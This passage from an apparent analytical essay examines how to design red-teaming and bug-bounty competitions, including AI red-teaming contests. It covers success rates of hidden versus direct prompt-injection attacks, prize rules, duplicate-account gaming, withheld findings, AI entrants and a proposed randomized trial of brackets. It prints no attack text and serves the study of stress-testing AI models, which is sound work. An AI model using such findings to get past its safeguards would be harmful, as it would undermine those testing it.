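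*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, 27.1% of attacks hidden in outside material succeeded, compared with 5.7% of attacks typed directly into the chat. The mix of attacks therefore affects the overall success rate against a model. The organisers also warned that OpenAI's o3 might look weaker than it was because it joined late, when participants presumably had more practice. Recording only whether anyone broke a model would not have distinguished the models, because participants broke every model on every type of target.

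To compare models fairly, an organiser could assign participants to them at random, pay a fixed fee for a set number of attempts, and add a small payment for each success. Prizes for rank would make the comparison less fair because they draw people to the easiest targets.

Duplicates help with this aim because they indicate how many flaws remain undiscovered. If two people search independently and each finds four flaws, two of which both found, a standard estimate of the total is 4 × 4/2, or 8. These are the average results for two experts in the ten-flaw example, so the estimate leaves out the two flaws that experts cannot find. Using only similar people can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

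Another approach, proposed in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), is to plant flaws and offer prizes for finding them, to give people more reason to search. The planted flaws could also help measure how thorough the search was. If participants find eight of ten planted flaws, they have probably found about 80% of the real flaws that are equally hard to find. But it is hard to make planted flaws that resemble real ones.

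### Rank prizes or payment per finding

Suppose one expert and ten novices search the system with ten flaws. They find 5.95 different flaws on average. If the organiser pays $100 for each flaw found, to a randomly chosen finder of that flaw, the expected cost is $595. The organiser could instead offer a single $595 prize to whoever finds the most flaws, breaking ties at random.

| Rule | Expert's expected pay | Each novice's expected pay | Novices' combined share |
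|---|---|---|---|
| $595 for the most flaws | $559 | $3.60 | 6% |
| $100 for each flaw | $362 | $23 | 39% |

A novice who values the time needed at $10 would take part only if the organiser paid for each flaw, because under the rank prize even the only novice to enter would expect about $7. Paying for each flaw also gives an expert with a safe lead a reason to continue.

The main drawback of paying for each finding is that the total cost is unpredictable. Google's bug bounties paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Dividing a fixed pool in proportion to findings limits the cost, but makes each person's pay depend on how much their rivals find. Rank prizes also limit the cost, and they suit an organiser who wants the best single attack if entries are ranked by severity rather than by number of successes.

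Payment per finding does not keep people searching indefinitely. Maillart and colleagues found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than rewards rose, so it paid to move to a new one. For each new programme that opened in a month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each. They suggest publicising major software updates and temporarily raising rewards to bring people back. An AI competition can similarly add new targets each week.

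### Multiple accounts and shared findings

If a competition pays every participant who reports a flaw, regardless of who else found it, one person can collect twice by reporting it from two accounts. Two people can also exchange findings. If each has found four flaws that the other missed, exchanging them raises both scores to eight, although the organiser learns nothing new.

Electisec, an auditing firm, describes how this affected Code4rena, a platform where people compete to find flaws in blockchain software. Code4rena at first let anonymous users register freely, then responded to multiple accounts by reducing the points for a flaw as more people reported it. HackenProof, a similar platform, gives each of the N people who report a flaw a weight of

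0.9ᴺ⁻¹/N

HackenProof states that reporting the same flaw from several accounts does not bring in more money. That is true only if nobody else finds it. This is the combined weight one person can earn for a single flaw:

| Accounts used | No other finder | One other finder | Four other finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

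If four other people have found the same flaw, a finder who reports it again from a second account raises their total weight by half. The formula therefore deters duplicate reports less effectively for common findings, which are the easiest to copy, than for rare ones. Paying only the first person to report a flaw removes the gain from duplicate reports, but turns the search into a race and leaves slower finders unpaid.

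Organisers therefore also need rules about identity. Code4rena's *Code of Conduct* forbids alternate accounts, and the platform can demand proof of identity. Participants may work together openly, but Code4rena pays a team as one participant. Honest teamwork pays better under HackenProof's formula, because two people who share a flaw earn a combined weight of 1 if they report it as a team and 0.9 if they report it separately.

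### Withheld findings

Participants may also keep a finding to themselves until it is worth more. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment in which the reward rises steadily and only the first person to report a bug gets paid. Suppose the reward starts at $500 and rises by $10 a day, and a finder thinks there is a 1% chance each day that somebody else will report the same bug. The finder should wait until the expected daily loss, 1% of the reward, matches the $10 daily gain. That happens when the reward reaches $1,000, after 50 days. If the daily risk is 4%, the expected loss from waiting is at least $20 a day, so the finder should report immediately.

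A rising reward therefore delays the rarest findings most, and an organiser may want those soonest. A constant reward avoids this problem within a competition, but participants could still save an attack for a later competition with larger prizes. The organiser can reduce this risk by announcing that it will fix reported weaknesses between competitions, since a saved attack might then stop working.

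If competitors publish a finding too early, others can copy it. Code4rena disqualifies people from future events for revealing flaws publicly before it publishes its report.

### Automated entrants

Gray Swan bans automated tools from its competitions, but many software-security contests now admit AI systems. These systems can make many attempts cheaply, so they may leave people with little chance of a prize. In 2023, Code4rena tried an early form of separate bracket. Code4rena says automated tools competed in the first hour of each contest for up to 10% of the prize pool. The flaws in the winning report then became ineligible for further rewards, so people could concentrate on what the tools had missed. Code4rena now lists this format among its past rules.

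HackerOne began admitting AI systems under special rules in February 2025. Prins reports in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that one of them, XBOW, soon led the platform's American leaderboard. By August it was first worldwide, according to XBOW (2025). Critics told CyberScoop that it was unfair to compare a company's tool with individuals, and HackerOne separated the two on its leaderboards.

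The split changed the rankings, but people and AI systems could still compete for the same bounties. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* reports that AI systems did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individuals still found most of the high-impact ones. These results do not show whether the new leaderboards kept more people involved. If reputation matters as little as Akgul and colleagues found, the effect on participation may be small.

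AI systems have since become strong competitors in contests that mix them with people. *Shuttle* (2026) describes an AI system that finished third in a contest that ended in November 2026 and had 896 participants and a $50,000 prize pool. The system found 34 of the 72 flaws that counted towards the score, including six of the eight most serious. An organiser who relied on it alone would have missed more than half of the flaws.

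Sherlock, another auditing platform, reports a similar result from a review of the blockchain company Polygon's software by more than 200 people and AI systems. AI systems were among the participants that found the largest share of the flaws, but no participant came close to finding them all. Sherlock now sells reviews that combine people with AI, and it measures what each adds to the others' findings. Sherlock is describing its own product, but the measure suits an organiser who wants to find distinct failures.

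Other organisers run contests only for AI. Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, held one in early 2026 and scored the agents partly on hidden tests. People don't have to compete against AI in such contests, but organisers cannot learn from them what human entrants would have contributed.

In the ten-flaw example, a second expert adds two flaws because the experts search independently. If both were copies of one AI system and found exactly the same flaws, the second would add none. An organiser could therefore run the available AI systems first, exclude the flaws they find, and pay people for finding others, as Code4rena did. An organiser that wants to measure robustness should report results for people and AI separately, because they can differ greatly in the number and type of attempts they make.

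AI entrants also make judging more work. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports of flaws in widely used software, paused new submissions in 2026 after a flood of AI-assisted reports, according to SecurityWeek. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google now prefers short reports with concrete proof of a bug. Any rule that pays for findings needs a similar standard of proof, or participants can profit from submitting many doubtful claims.

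### A trial of brackets and handicaps

No AI red-teaming competition appears to have tested skill brackets or handicaps in a randomized experiment. The Topcoder study only simulated narrower divisions, so it cannot show whether brackets would help people find more failures in an AI system.

A competition the size of the 2025 challenge could run such a test. The organiser would first hold a short qualifying round, with pay for each success, to estimate everyone's skill. It would announce the later rules only after this round, so that nobody could gain by sandbagging. It would then divide 2,000 people into 100 groups of 20, with a similar mix of skill and activity in each, and assign 25 groups at random to each of four rules:

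| Rule | How the group's prize money is divided |
|---|---|
| Rank prizes | Largest prizes for the most points |
| Handicap | The same prizes, with extra weight on weaker participants' points |
| Brackets | Separate rank prizes for the stronger and weaker halves |
| Payment per finding | Equal shares of the money for each distinct failure |

Every group would have the same budget, models and time. The organiser should assign a reward rule to each whole group, because people in the same contest affect each other's chances, and prevent groups from sharing attacks. Judges who did not know which rule applied would decide which failures were distinct and how serious they were. The analysis should include people who dropped out, since a rule that drives weaker participants away could otherwise look successful.

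The main results would be the number of distinct failures each group found and the severity of the worst one. If the number of failures varied between groups with a standard deviation of five, 25 groups per rule would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four failures per group between two rules. The organiser should also combine the findings of all the groups under each rule, because a rule might help every group find more failures but lead them all to the same ones. To compare the models' robustness as well, the organiser could randomly assign each participant a fixed number of attempts on each model before the prize competition began.
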